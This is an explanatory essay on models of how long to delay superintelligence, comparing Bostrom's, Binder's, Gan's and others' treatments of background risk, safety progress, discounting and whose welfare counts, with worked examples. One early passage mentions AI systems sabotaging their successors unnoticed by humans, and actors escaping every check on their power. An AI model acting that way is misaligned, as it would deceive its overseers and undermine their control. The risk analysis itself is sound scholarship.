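# Models of how long to delay superintelligence, and what they assume

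## What a model of delay has to specify

Superintelligence is AI that would far surpass people at practically all intellectual work. A small literature in economics and philosophy is about how long people should wait before using it if it could kill everyone but could also cure most of what kills people now.

One worry about superintelligence is that it may arrive fast. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine better than any person at all intellectual work could therefore design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses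 years of advances into months or less. They describe a feedback loop in which AI systems do a growing share of AI research. This enlarges the effective research workforce, which then builds better systems that enlarge it further. Better software alone might drive the loop, because a company can use an improved system in its own research almost at once, whereas new chips and data centres take years.

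It is unclear whether this will happen. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and list frictions that might stop the loop: ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and training needs data, some tasks are hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. They also think automated research has not yet raised productivity enough for an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

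People who want to slow down before or during an intelligence explosion mostly argue that the dangers would grow faster than the remedies. Ord expects the acceleration to favour capabilities over safety research, deliberation inside the companies and society's ability to respond. Bigger jumps between successive systems would also leave less chance to learn from the harm that moderately capable systems do. Chan and colleagues add that humans who no longer do the research may lose the expertise to notice that a system is sabotaging its successors, and that a state or company that gets far enough ahead may escape every check on its power. Proposed remedies include speed limits on capability growth, compulsory pauses at set capability levels and bans on some kinds of self-improvement.

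Delaying superintelligence also does harm, because cures arrive later. A model of delay weighs that harm against the danger of superintelligence on a single scale, so it has to specify who decides, what waiting makes worse, what waiting improves and whose welfare counts.

Most timing models also simplify the launch of superintelligence to a single date, when it goes into use at scale. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) concedes that there may instead be a long series of advances and deployments, but he expects the reasoning to still apply. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models capability as rising along a scale over many months, with danger throughout.

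### Who decides

A model of delay has to specify who chooses the date. The simplest choice is a planner, an imagined single decision-maker who sets the date or the pace for everyone. Bostrom compares this assumption to a knob with different dates on it, and acknowledges that nobody has such a knob. The best date may be unattainable, or attainable only by methods that risk making the timing worse. The planner's optimum is still worth computing, because without it we can't tell whether a race between developers goes too fast, or by how much.

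In a model with rivals, two or more developers each choose for themselves, and the best choice for one depends on what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has two developers choose a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing), where slowing or pausing helps safety keep up. The solution to such a model is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone, rather than a single optimum. Suppose that either developer would lose its market by slowing down while the other raced. Then racing by both is an equilibrium, even if both would be happier had both slowed. If each is also content to pause for as long as the other does, pausing by both is a second equilibrium.

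Rivalry can therefore produce outcomes that the players regret. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. They find that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. A planner acting for those firms would presumably call off the race.

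Some models that include a competitor are still planner models. In Gan's model, a regulator sets rules for one leading lab, and the rival appears only as a deadline. No stage of development may arrive more than about a year late, because the rival would have caught up by then. The deadline represents the lab's lead in months, and it stays fixed whatever the regulator does. A real rival might slow down or speed up in response, and only a model in which the rival makes its own choices can capture that.

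### What waiting costs

The most direct harm from delay is background mortality, the rate at which people die of ordinary causes during the delay. Bostrom puts it at 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. In models of economic growth, people lose income they would otherwise have had. A firm loses profit and perhaps its lead.

Many of these downsides are risks that last as long as the delay does, and modellers express such risks as hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan shows how to convert a hazard rate into a probability. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability that the event happens within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The probability is below 12% because the event can happen in a later month only if it has not happened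 in an earlier one. The gap is trivial over one year, but over ten years at the same rate the cumulative hazard is 1.2 and the probability is about 70%. A cumulative hazard can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. In reverse, a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

State risk builds up with time spent in a situation. The forum entry *State vs. step risk* uses the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely to have happened by 2030 than by 2029. Transition risk, which some papers call "step risk", comes from making a step, however long the step takes. The standard example is the launch of a superintelligence. The distinction seems to go back to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that the two interact, because a superintelligence that turned out well might end the other dangers,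 and each year of delay would then mean another year of exposure to them.

Delay by itself does not change a transition risk. A launch with a 50% chance of going wrong today would have the same chance in 2040 if nobody learned anything in between.

AI can pose both kinds of risk at once. In Gan's model, running the current system creates state risk for every month it is in use, and training a stronger one creates transition risk for every unit of capability gained. Slowing down spreads the same gains over more months, which increases the state risk and leaves the transition risk unchanged. For example, if a deployed system carries a steady hazard of 1% a month and safety research achieves nothing, taking two years instead of one to develop its successor raises the chance of a catastrophe from the deployed system from 11% to 21%. A full pause stops the transition risk for as long as the pause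 lasts, but the deployed system remains dangerous.

It matters a great deal how dangerous it is to stand still, and authors disagree about it. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticize a growing literature for treating stagnation as perfectly safe. They argue that once any risky technology exists, further development can also lower the danger, for example by bringing technical solutions sooner. Fudenberg and Koh take a position in between. In their model, the hazard is zero as long as the most advanced firm stays at or below a safety threshold, and positive above that threshold even if both firms have stopped work.

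### What waiting improves

Delay is worthwhile only if something improves in the meantime. In nearly all of these models, the improvement comes from safety progress, the rate at which research lowers the chance that a launch, or a more capable system, ends in catastrophe.

Models of delay differ in what makes safety improve. In Bostrom's basic model, the risk at launch falls steadily each year. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the safety threshold rises at a constant rate, whatever the firms do. In Gan's, a lab divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research, and protection grows with the amount used for safety research. Any pause adds some safety if safety improves with time alone, but if it depends on research, a lab that stops improving its AI models and uses all its computing power to serve paying customers adds none.

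Delay can also provide information. Bostrom distinguishes work that makes a system safer from tests that show how safe it already is. Tests can justify a delay even if they leave the system unchanged, because a bad result lets the decision-maker hold off on deploying it.

The size of the improvement is the least well-supported number in these models. Gan says nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard, and he designs his analysis around that gap. Most other modellers assume a rate or try several.

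### Whose welfare counts

A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist, while an impersonal view also counts the lives of people who may exist in the future. The two views can disagree about a fifty-year delay that lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Most adults alive today would die before the launch, so on a person-affecting view they would give up a great deal for very little. On an impersonal view, the delay may be worthwhile because the lower risk protects every later generation. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view in his 2026 paper, where he compares a launch to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work.

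Models with rivals often count much less than either view does. The players in Fudenberg and Koh's game care only about their own profits, so a disaster matters to them only because it ends those profits permanently. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that cared about some of the social loss would find it easier to hold back. When a model of this sort produces a race, part of the reason may be that its players ignore losses to the rest of society.

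A model must also specify how much later welfare counts. A discount rate sets how much less weight a benefit gets for each year it is delayed. At 3% a year, a benefit ten years away has about 74% of the weight it would have today, and one a century away has about 5%. Bostrom uses discounting only for pure time preference, which means caring less about something simply because it comes later. People also prefer early benefits because they may not live to enjoy late ones, but his model already includes the chance of dying, so adding it to the discount rate would count it twice.

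### A running example

Timing models are easier to compare if they start from the same inputs. Suppose that a launch today carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, and that each year of safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10%. After t years the risk at launch is

p(t) = 0.5 × 0.9^t = 0.5 × e^(−0.105t).

The 0.105 (−ln 0.9) is the continuous rate equivalent to a 10% cut over a full year, and most of the equations need the rate in this form. The cut is 10% of the remaining risk, not ten percentage points a year, which would eliminate the risk in five years.

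| Years of delay | Risk of catastrophe at launch |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 5 | 29.5% |
| 10 | 17.4% |
| 20 | 6.1% |

Both inputs are illustrative, not estimates of the real danger. Bostrom tries seven starting risks from 1% to 99%, and 50% is the middle one. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to a forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. The yearly 10% isn't based on any measurement. The model also assumes the rate is constant, though safety research could progress in bursts or stall.

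The first year of waiting reduces the risk by five percentage points, and the tenth reduces it by a little under two. Whether the tenth year is worth waiting depends on how much is lost by waiting a year, which the two inputs don't specify.

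## Waiting to protect the long-term future

On an impersonal view, a planner's simplest aim is for civilization to survive and have a long future. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how much a delay would lose if that future spread across the stars. The Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy, has roughly ten trillion stars. His cautious estimate is that if each star supported ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. His larger estimate, about 10^29 lives a second, assumes that computers built around the stars could run simulated minds.

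Despite these figures, Bostrom concludes that safety matters more than speed. Any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, a tiny fraction of the billions of years that galaxies last, whereas a civilization that destroys itself loses its whole future. He therefore considers a cut of one percentage point in existential risk (the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential) to be worth more than ten million years of delay. For example, if the future would last a billion years and be equally good throughout, an extra percentage point in the probability of having that future is worth 1% of a billion years, or ten million years. Starting ten million years late would lose no more than that. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, a topic page on a discussion site for effective altruists, people who use the phrase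 today often mean the loss from extinction rather than the loss from delay.

How much delay a given reduction in risk justifies depends heavily on giving later lives full weight. Bostrom thinks the loss from delay would still be enormous with some discounting. But at a discount rate of 0.1% a year, raising the chance of success from 50% to 51% justifies a delay of only about 20 years. The conclusion also changes on a person-affecting view. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone with that view would have to balance speed against safety.

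His calculation also leaves out the risk that civilization is destroyed while it waits. A civilization with a 0.1% chance of destruction each year has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and practically no chance of lasting ten million. So even a planner who cares only about the long-term future can wait too long.

### Surviving the wait and then the launch

In 2021 Damon Binder posted a minimal model of this problem on the Effective Altruism Forum. His planner wants to maximize the probability of a good outcome, which requires civilization to survive until superintelligence is launched and the launch to go well. Before the launch, civilization faces a background hazard, the yearly chance of extinction from all other causes. A failed launch causes extinction, and a successful one ends all other dangers. Binder treats every good outcome as equally good and leaves out outcomes worse than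 extinction.

Let h be the background hazard and a(t) the probability that a launch in year t succeeds, so that a(t) = 1 − p(t). If h is constant, civilization survives until year t with probability e^(−ht), and the probability of a good outcome is

P(t) = e^(−ht) × a(t).

Waiting slightly longer has two effects. The launch becomes safer, at a rate of a′(t) a year. Civilization may also be destroyed in the meantime, which lowers the chance of success at a rate of h × a(t), because an earlier disaster makes a difference only if the launch would have gone well. Differentiating P(t) gives

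P′(t) = e^(−ht) × [a′(t) − h × a(t)].

The planner should keep waiting while the expression in brackets is positive, and the best date comes when

a′(t) / a(t) = h.

According to Bostrom's 2026 paper, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. In the running example, the first year of safety work raises the chance of a successful launch from 50% to 55%, a proportional gain of 10%. Launching immediately would therefore be justified only if the background hazard were at least about 10% a year.

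Some results hold however safety improves. Waiting is right while the launch risk falls each year by more percentage points than the annual background hazard, because a(t) can't exceed 1. If the hazard never drops below some positive level, the planner must launch eventually, however dangerous the launch, because otherwise extinction is certain. Launching now succeeds with probability a(0), while launching in year t succeeds with probability at most e^(−ht), so waiting longer than ln(1/a(0))/h years can't be worthwhile. For a launch with a 50% chance of success today, the limit is 693 years at an annual hazard of 0.1% and 69 years at 1%, both far below ten million years.

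To get an actual date, suppose that the launch risk falls at a constant rate r, so that p(t) = p(0) × e^(−rt). Then a′(t) = r × p(t), and the condition for the best date becomes r × p = h × (1 − p). Solving for p gives the highest launch risk that the planner should accept:

launch threshold = h / (h + r).

The time needed to reach it is

wait = (1/r) × ln(p(0) / launch threshold).

If the risk is already below the threshold, the planner launches at once. The threshold doesn't depend on the starting risk, which affects only how long the planner waits.

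### The running example

If the background hazard is 0.1% a year until a successful launch ends it, and r = 0.105, the threshold is 0.001/0.106, or about 0.9%. The launch risk takes about 38 years to fall from 50% to that threshold. Civilization has a 96% chance of surviving that long and a 99% chance of then surviving the launch, for an overall chance of 95%.

At a background hazard of 1% a year, the threshold rises to 8.7% and the wait shrinks to about 17 years. Even with the best date, the overall chance of success is then only 77%.

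| Years of delay | Chance of success, hazard 0.1% a year | Chance of success, hazard 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 82% | 75% |
| 17 | 90% | 77% |
| 38 | 95% | 68% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% |

At the lower hazard, launching twenty years too early loses almost five percentage points, compared with about one for launching twenty years too late.

The length of the wait depends much more on the rate of safety progress than on the starting risk. With the hazard at 0.1%, the planner waits 29 years if the starting risk is 20%, 38 years if it is 50%, and 44 years if it is 99%. If each year of work cut the remaining risk by 1% instead of 10%, a planner starting at 50% would wait 170 years and then accept a launch risk of 9%.

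### How large the background hazard is

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* compares the same two quantities without Binder's equations. It takes most of its figures from *The Precipice*, Ord's 2020 book on existential risk. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 a century, and from nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. Together with a few smaller items, these state risks come to about 0.003% a year. The 2022 paper guesses that an AI launch today would carry a 50% risk and that alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point a year, roughly 300 times what the state risks add. It concludes that, considering state risk alone, the world could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without much danger.

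Binder's formula suggests little reason to wait nearly that long. In the running example, a hazard of 0.003% gives a threshold of 0.03%, which the planner reaches after 71 years. By then safety work has removed nearly all the launch risk, so even a tiny hazard outweighs the remaining benefit of waiting.

New technologies are a larger danger. Ord's estimates for this century are 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen technologies and 1 in 50 for other risks of human origin. If these risks are independent, they combine to about 8%, or about 0.09% a year if spread evenly over the century. The assumed 0.1% is therefore in line with Ord's judgement. But his figures are one person's estimates, and there is no record of past human extinctions to check them against.

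These dangers also wouldn't arrive evenly over time, and the 2022 paper treats them as transition risks. This supports an argument for speed: if superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can help people through the later transitions, leaving only one dangerous step to face without help. The paper objects that hurrying also leaves less time for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit. How much this matters depends on how risky the launch still is. If waiting means first going through an 8% risk from other technologies, a launch risk of 50% has to fall only to about 46% to make up for that, which takes less than a year in the running example. A launch risk of 10% has to fall to about 2%, which takes more than fourteen years. The argument for going first is therefore weak while AI is very dangerous and gets stronger as AI becomes safer. The paper favors slowing the other dangerous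 technologies as well, so that a longer wait for AI doesn't mean more exposure to them.

I find no good support for one of its assumptions, the straight-line fall in risk.

The paper calls this fall of one percentage point a year a guess. A constant rate implies that getting from 2% to 1% takes no longer than getting from 50% to 49%, which would be surprising if researchers solve the easiest problems first. The shape of the curve also changes the advice. With a straight-line fall and any background hazard below 1%, the planner should wait the full fifty years until the launch risk reaches zero. If the risk instead falls proportionally, as in the running example, it never reaches zero, and the planner has to accept some risk.

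### Which assumptions matter most

Binder assumes that a successful launch ends every other danger. If it instead leaves a smaller hazard of k a year, no civilization survives forever, so the planner has to maximize something else, such as the expected number of years civilization lasts. The threshold becomes (h − k)/(h + r), which reduces to Binder's when k is zero and has the same form Bostrom derives for individual lifespans in his 2026 paper. If superintelligence removed only half of a 0.1% hazard, the threshold would fall to about 0.5% and the wait would grow from 38 years to 44. If superintelligence removed none of the hazard, this planner would have no reason to launch, because it values only survival.

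The model also assumes that a failed launch destroys all future value. That is right if the result is a dead planet, but an AI system that displaced humanity might build its own civilization, and people disagree about whether that civilization would have any value. If it were half as valuable as a good outcome, the acceptable launch risk would double to 1.9%. Safety work takes six or seven years to halve the risk, so the wait would be shorter by that amount.

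Safety work has to continue during the wait. If a pause stopped it completely, r would be zero and the threshold would be 100%, so the planner should launch immediately at any risk short of certain failure. Research progress may also depend on how advanced AI is, not just on how much time passes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests that alignment work becomes more useful as superintelligence approaches, because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right kind of system. Launch risk could rise during a delay if cheaper hardware let more organizations build superintelligence, including some that couldn't afford a safety team.

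A constant background hazard simplifies the model, but the condition a′/a = h also works with a hazard that changes over time. AI may well change the hazard. Bostrom warns that systems just short of AGI could spread the ability to make bioweapons or raise the stakes between states enough to start a major war. If the hazard in the running example were 0.1% for ten years and 1% after that, the planner should launch after about 17 years instead of 38. Economic growth could also raise or lower the hazard.

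When the hazard changes over time, the condition can give the wrong launch date. Binder notes that it is only a local test, since waiting a little longer may lower the chance of success while waiting much longer raises it. If the hazard is 1% a year for twenty years and then falls permanently to 0.1%, the condition first holds after about 17 years. Judged from the start, a plan to launch then has a 77% chance of success, but a plan to wait until year 38 has an 80% chance, even with the added risk of disaster during the wait.

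The assumption that people can build superintelligence whenever they try is less restrictive than it looks. Binder points out that a harmless failure leaves the world as it was, so the chance of one doesn't affect whether trying is better than doing nothing. This no longer holds if failed attempts do damage, for example by provoking a war. If construction takes an unpredictable number of years, the planner has to start before the launch risk reaches the threshold and be able to hold back a system finished early.

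### Actors who care about their own survival

Binder was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He worried more about individual actors, most of whom care mainly about their own survival, or that of their descendants or ideals. Many events could destroy a particular government without destroying humanity, so the government faces a higher hazard than humanity does, and the formula gives it a higher threshold for acceptable launch risk.

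In the running example, if humanity's hazard is 0.1% a year and a government threatened by nuclear war puts its own at 1%, the government will launch after 17 years at a risk of 8.7%. Humanity's chance of a good outcome is then 90%, when it would have been 95% if the government had waited until year 38. This can happen even if the government is neither reckless nor mistaken about the danger.

In Binder's model, publishing a safety technique can increase existential risk if it brings the danger below a selfish actor's threshold for launching but leaves it above humanity's. Suppose that the launch risk is 10% and somebody publishes a technique that cuts it to 8%. The government, which was going to wait, now launches, and humanity faces an 8% risk that it could have reduced much further by waiting. The effect requires an actor that is able to launch and close to its threshold. If the same technique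 had cut the risk to 0.5%, publishing it would have been good for everyone.

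## Waiting while existing people die

Binder's planner waits 38 years in the running example because its objective counts only the survival of civilization. At 62 million deaths a year, more than two billion people would die of ordinary causes in that time, and the objective gives those deaths no weight. On a person-affecting view, they are the main reason not to wait.

Bostrom's 2026 paper is about a planner who wants the people alive today to live as many more years as possible. In the model, a failed launch kills everyone at once, and a successful one brings medicine that stops ageing. For this planner, human extinction is exactly as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive.

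### Launch now or never

Suppose first that the planner must either launch immediately or give up superintelligence forever. Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, everyone's death rate would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and stay there. People would then have about 1,400 years left on average (1/0.0007).

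A launch that kills everyone with probability x raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. Close to that limit the launch gains almost nothing, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average. At the 50% risk of the running example, it is worth 700.

The threshold is high because the assumed gain is enormous. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people already have left, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good. The 97% figure therefore doesn't apply for anyone who doubts that superintelligence could stop ageing.

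When Bostrom posted the paper to the forum LessWrong, several readers thought he was saying that a 97% risk of extinction is acceptable. He replied that this description was highly misleading. The model shows only that, given its assumptions, launching superintelligence now raises life expectancy at any risk up to that level. He thought this worth showing because some opponents of AI had claimed or implied the opposite. The misreading is understandable because his table of thresholds is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". The comparison between launching now and never launching also leaves out launching later, which may be better than both.

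The calculation assumes that everyone gets the 1,400 years. One commenter asked what would happen if only billionaires got the treatment. Average life expectancy would then hardly rise. Even if one person in ten got it, the threshold would fall to about 77%. Another commenter objected that an AI disaster could be worse than death, for example if the people who controlled the AI kept everyone else in permanent servitude. The model assigns zero value to life after any failed launch. If some failures instead meant 1,400 years as bad as the good years are good, a good outcome would have to be about three percentage points likelier than such a failure to match the 40 years that people would have had anyway.

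### Choosing a date

The timing model lets the planner wait while safety improves. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5%, to match the 40 years. Let m1 be the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1400. As in the running example, the launch risk is p(t) = p0 × e^(−rt), where p0 is the risk today. The expected number of years a person has left, if the launch is in year t, is

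E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 × t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 × t) × (1 − p(t)) / m1.

The first term is the average number of years people live during the wait, including those who die before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

For someone still alive in year t, waiting a little longer has three effects:

- a safer launch, worth r × p(t) / m1 life-years per year of waiting
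- ordinary life in the meantime, worth one life-year per year
- the chance of dying before the launch and missing the long life it might have brought, which costs m0 × (1 − p(t)) / m1.

At the best date the gains equal the cost. Multiplying through by m1 and rearranging gives p(t) × (m0 + r) = m0 − m1, so the highest launch risk the planner should accept is

launch threshold = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r),

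and the risk falls to that level after

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)].

This is Binder's condition with the chance that a person dies in place of the chance that civilization does.

In the running example, the threshold is 18.6%, and the launch risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far, the same time as in Bostrom's table. At the start, waiting another year gains about 74 life-years through safety and loses about 18 through deaths. By the best launch date, the gain from safety has fallen to about 27 and the loss has risen to about 28. The year of ordinary life makes up the difference.

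| Years of delay | Chance of living until the launch | Launch risk | Expected years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 700 |
| 5 | 88% | 29.5% | 875 |
| 9.4 | 79% | 18.6% | 910 |
| 20 | 61% | 6.1% | 813 |
| 38 | 39% | 0.9% | 561 |

The 38-year wait that suits Binder's planner is worse for existing people than launching today at even odds, because most of them would be dead by then. The person-affecting planner still waits more than nine years to get the launch risk below one in five, even though about a fifth of the people it cares about die in that time.

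Some readers objected that the 1,400 years were arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that they were, somewhat. A larger number would not make immediate launch best in the running example, though one reader thought that a million or a billion years would do so in all but extreme cases. If a successful launch abolished death altogether, m1 would be zero and the best wait would still be 9.1 years, because a longer life after the launch raises the stakes of a failed launch about as much as it raises the stakes of dying first. But if people had 60 years left after a successful launch instead of 1,400, the best wait would be 19.5 years.

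### Fast and slow safety progress

Both very fast and very slow safety progress shorten the wait. If each year of work removed 90% of the remaining risk, the planner would wait only about 1.7 years and launch at a risk of 1%. This threshold is much lower than in the running example because each extra month of waiting removes a large share of the remaining risk, but the risk also falls to the threshold quickly.

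If safety progress is 1% a year, the risk threshold for launching immediately is 69%, so Bostrom's planner launches at once despite a 50% risk. It does so because the first year of waiting would gain about 7 life-years through safety but lose nearly 18 through deaths. With no safety progress, launching at once is best even at a 95% risk.

For a starting risk of 50%, immediate launch is best whenever safety progress is slower than about 2.3% a year. Above that rate, the best wait lengthens as progress gets faster, peaks at about 9.6 years when progress is around 7.6% a year, and then shortens. The running example's 10% is therefore close to the rate that justifies the longest wait. Under the model's other assumptions, a starting risk of 50% never justifies a delay of more than ten years, however fast safety research progresses.

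Higher starting risks allow longer waits. At 1% progress a year and a starting risk of 95%, the formula gives 31.4 years. Bostrom's table lists 14.3, a misprint that one commenter found by recalculating the whole table.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

So far, a year of life in the year 3000 has counted as much as a year of life now. Bostrom next applies a 3% annual discount rate for pure time preference. This reduces the 1,400 years after a successful launch to the equivalent of about 33 years lived now, and the 40 years that people already have to about 18. The potential gain falls from 35 times the potential loss to less than twice the loss.

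The 97% result does not hold at a 3% discount rate, where launching now is better than never launching only if the risk is below about 44%. Bostrom's table is consistent with this, since its entry for a 50% risk and no safety progress is "Never".

The best date changes much less. The discount rate ρ goes into the top of the formula, which becomes

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + ρ + r) / (m0 − m1)],

and the wait in the running example grows from 9.4 years to 11.3. The planner still wants to reach the long life, but it minds more about losing the ordinary years before then.

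Superintelligence might also make life better. If a year after the launch is twice as good as a year before it, and the discount rate stays at 3%, the wait falls to 6.7 years and the planner accepts a launch risk of about 25%. Without discounting, the same doubling would only shorten the wait from 9.4 years to 9.2, because the next few decades already count for little next to 1,400 years. Bostrom points out that a higher discount rate lengthens the wait if life after the launch is no better than life now, but shortens it if life becomes twice as good. In that second case, the wait falls from 7.7 years at a 1.5% rate to 5.7 years at 5%, because an impatient planner dislikes postponing the better life.

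Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, a planner with a 3% discount rate would still wait about 3.6 years in the running example. In the first few years, the odds of reaching that life improve faster through safety work than its value falls through death and discounting.

Finally, most people wouldn't risk their remaining life on a coin flip to double it. Bostrom represents this with a standard curve from economics, on which x life-years have a value proportional to x^0.74. Doubling someone's remaining life then makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable, so they would refuse the coin flip unless winning multiplied their remaining life by at least 2.55. The exponent comes from health economics, where estimates run from about 0.65 to 0.85. Adding this curve to the discount rate and the better life lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4.

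I don't put much weight on the 8.4. The health economists presumably asked about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether the same curve describes how people would value a nine-hundredth year of life. Bostrom also applies the curve to the average number of life-years that follow a good or a bad launch, so risk aversion applies to the chance of dying in the launch, while deaths during the wait only lower the average. If the curve applied to both kinds of death, risk aversion would lengthen the wait by less.

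### The flat death rate

The steady death rate of 2.5% a year is a less realistic assumption. It gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but it implies that one person in forty, or about 200 million people, would die in the first year of waiting. That is more than three times Bostrom's own figure of 62 million deaths a year, which is 0.76% of the world's population.

Both numbers can be right because death rates rise steeply with age. Most people alive today are young and have several decades of low risk ahead of them, followed by a few of high risk. A constant rate moves many of those deaths from the 2060s to next year. This doesn't affect the choice between launching now and never, which depends only on the average, but it greatly affects the assessment of a ten-year delay.

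If the death rate were a constant 0.76%, the formula would give a wait of 20 years and a launch risk of 6.1%. That wait is too long, because at that constant rate people would live more than 130 more years on average without superintelligence. People alive today will also be older in 2046, and more of them will be dying each year. When the death rate changes over time, the launch threshold depends on the rate at the launch date, so the wait should be between 9.4 and 20 years.

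As a rough check, suppose the death rate among people alive today starts at 0.76% and rises by a little under 4% a year, which gives them 40 more years on average. The best launch date is then about 15 years away, at a launch risk of about 10%. A proper calculation would use the number of people at each age and a life table, which lists the chance of dying at each age. The smooth curve used here is only an approximation, but it is enough to show that assuming a flat death rate shortens the best wait by several years.

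The table below gives the results for the running example. The results for the base case, discounting, better lives and risk aversion agree with Bostrom's tables, and the rest are new calculations using his formula.

| Assumptions | Best delay | Launch risk |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| A successful launch abolishes death | 9.1 years | 19.2% |
| A successful launch adds only 20 years | 19.5 years | 6.4% |
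| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good afterwards | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
| The same, with risk aversion | 8.4 years | 20.6% |
| Death rate of 0.76%, constant | 20 years | 6.1% |
| Death rate of 0.76%, rising with age | about 15 years | about 10% |

Correcting the death rate makes a bigger difference than adding discounting, better lives or risk aversion. Other medical progress could lower the death rate further and justify a longer wait. Some commenters made a similar point about cryonics, which freezes people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If superintelligence could do so, people frozen during the wait could still benefit from it. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, but notes that hardly anyone has signed up.

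### The old, the sick and the poor

An average over everybody hides large conflicts of interest. A sick or elderly person with a death rate of 10% a year can expect to live about ten more years. With the running example's launch risk, the formula gives that person a best delay of about four months, when the launch risk is 48%. A healthy 30-year-old might have a death rate of 0.1% a year that doubles every eight years. That person's best delay is about 22 years, when the launch risk is 5%.

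People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Bostrom therefore expects the best launch date to be earlier for people who are old, sick, poor or miserable than for people who are comfortable and secure. He doesn't claim that everyone in the first group would want an earlier launch, since an old woman might prefer a later date for her grandchildren's sake, and people disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is.

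Many moral theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, a position known as prioritarianism. Bostrom sees this as a reason to launch earlier than the model's average suggests. He argues that poor people have fewer years left on average than rich people, which makes them less able to wait. Poor countries have younger populations, but he says this only narrows the gap in remaining life expectancy and doesn't close it.

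The strength of the argument depends on what makes someone badly off. If it is having few years left, old people get extra weight, and they favor an early launch. Counting years lived so far instead gives children extra weight and favors a later launch. Bostrom rejects this second measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that lets them live to 50, with only one dose available. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely because she has lived less so far. He prefers to compare total lifespans, which would treat the two equally. In rich countries that again favors speed, because medical progress means young people can expect longer total lives than most of their elders. High infant mortality complicates the comparison in poor countries, and he leaves the answer there open.

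None of this is quantified, and it all assumes that the poor would get the new medicine. If rich countries kept it to themselves for thirty years, poor people would face the same risk from the launch as everyone else but benefit much less, and giving priority to the worse off would become an argument for delay.

The view that would lengthen the wait most is what Bostrom calls the "full cup": dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living far beyond seventy adds little, much as pouring more water into a full cup does. This makes a successful launch worth much less. Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 37 of the 40 years left before seventy. A launch that guaranteed all 40 would justify a risk of at most 7.5%, leaving aside any improvement in the quality of those years. Old people with full cups have little to lose from a failed launch, so the planner's concern shifts to the young.

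Bostrom thinks the full-cup view confuses old age with the things that usually come with it, such as illness, loneliness and the loss of friends. Superintelligence is supposed to remove the illness, and the friends would still be alive. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value more life, even in poor health, but it doesn't show whether they would value a thousand more years anywhere near a thousand times as much as one.

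### Counting only existing people

Most criticism of the paper is about whose interests it counts. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of someone who doesn't mind killing other people to avoid dying. He argued that choosing this view settles the answer before any modelling starts. If only the current generation matters and only AI can save it from death, then of course humanity should gamble on AI. Earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to stake everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and we might not be here if they had.

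Habryka is right that the view settles whether to launch at all, at least when people don't discount the future. But the charge that it settles everything goes too far, since it still implies a wait of nine years in the running example, and perhaps fifteen with a more realistic death rate.

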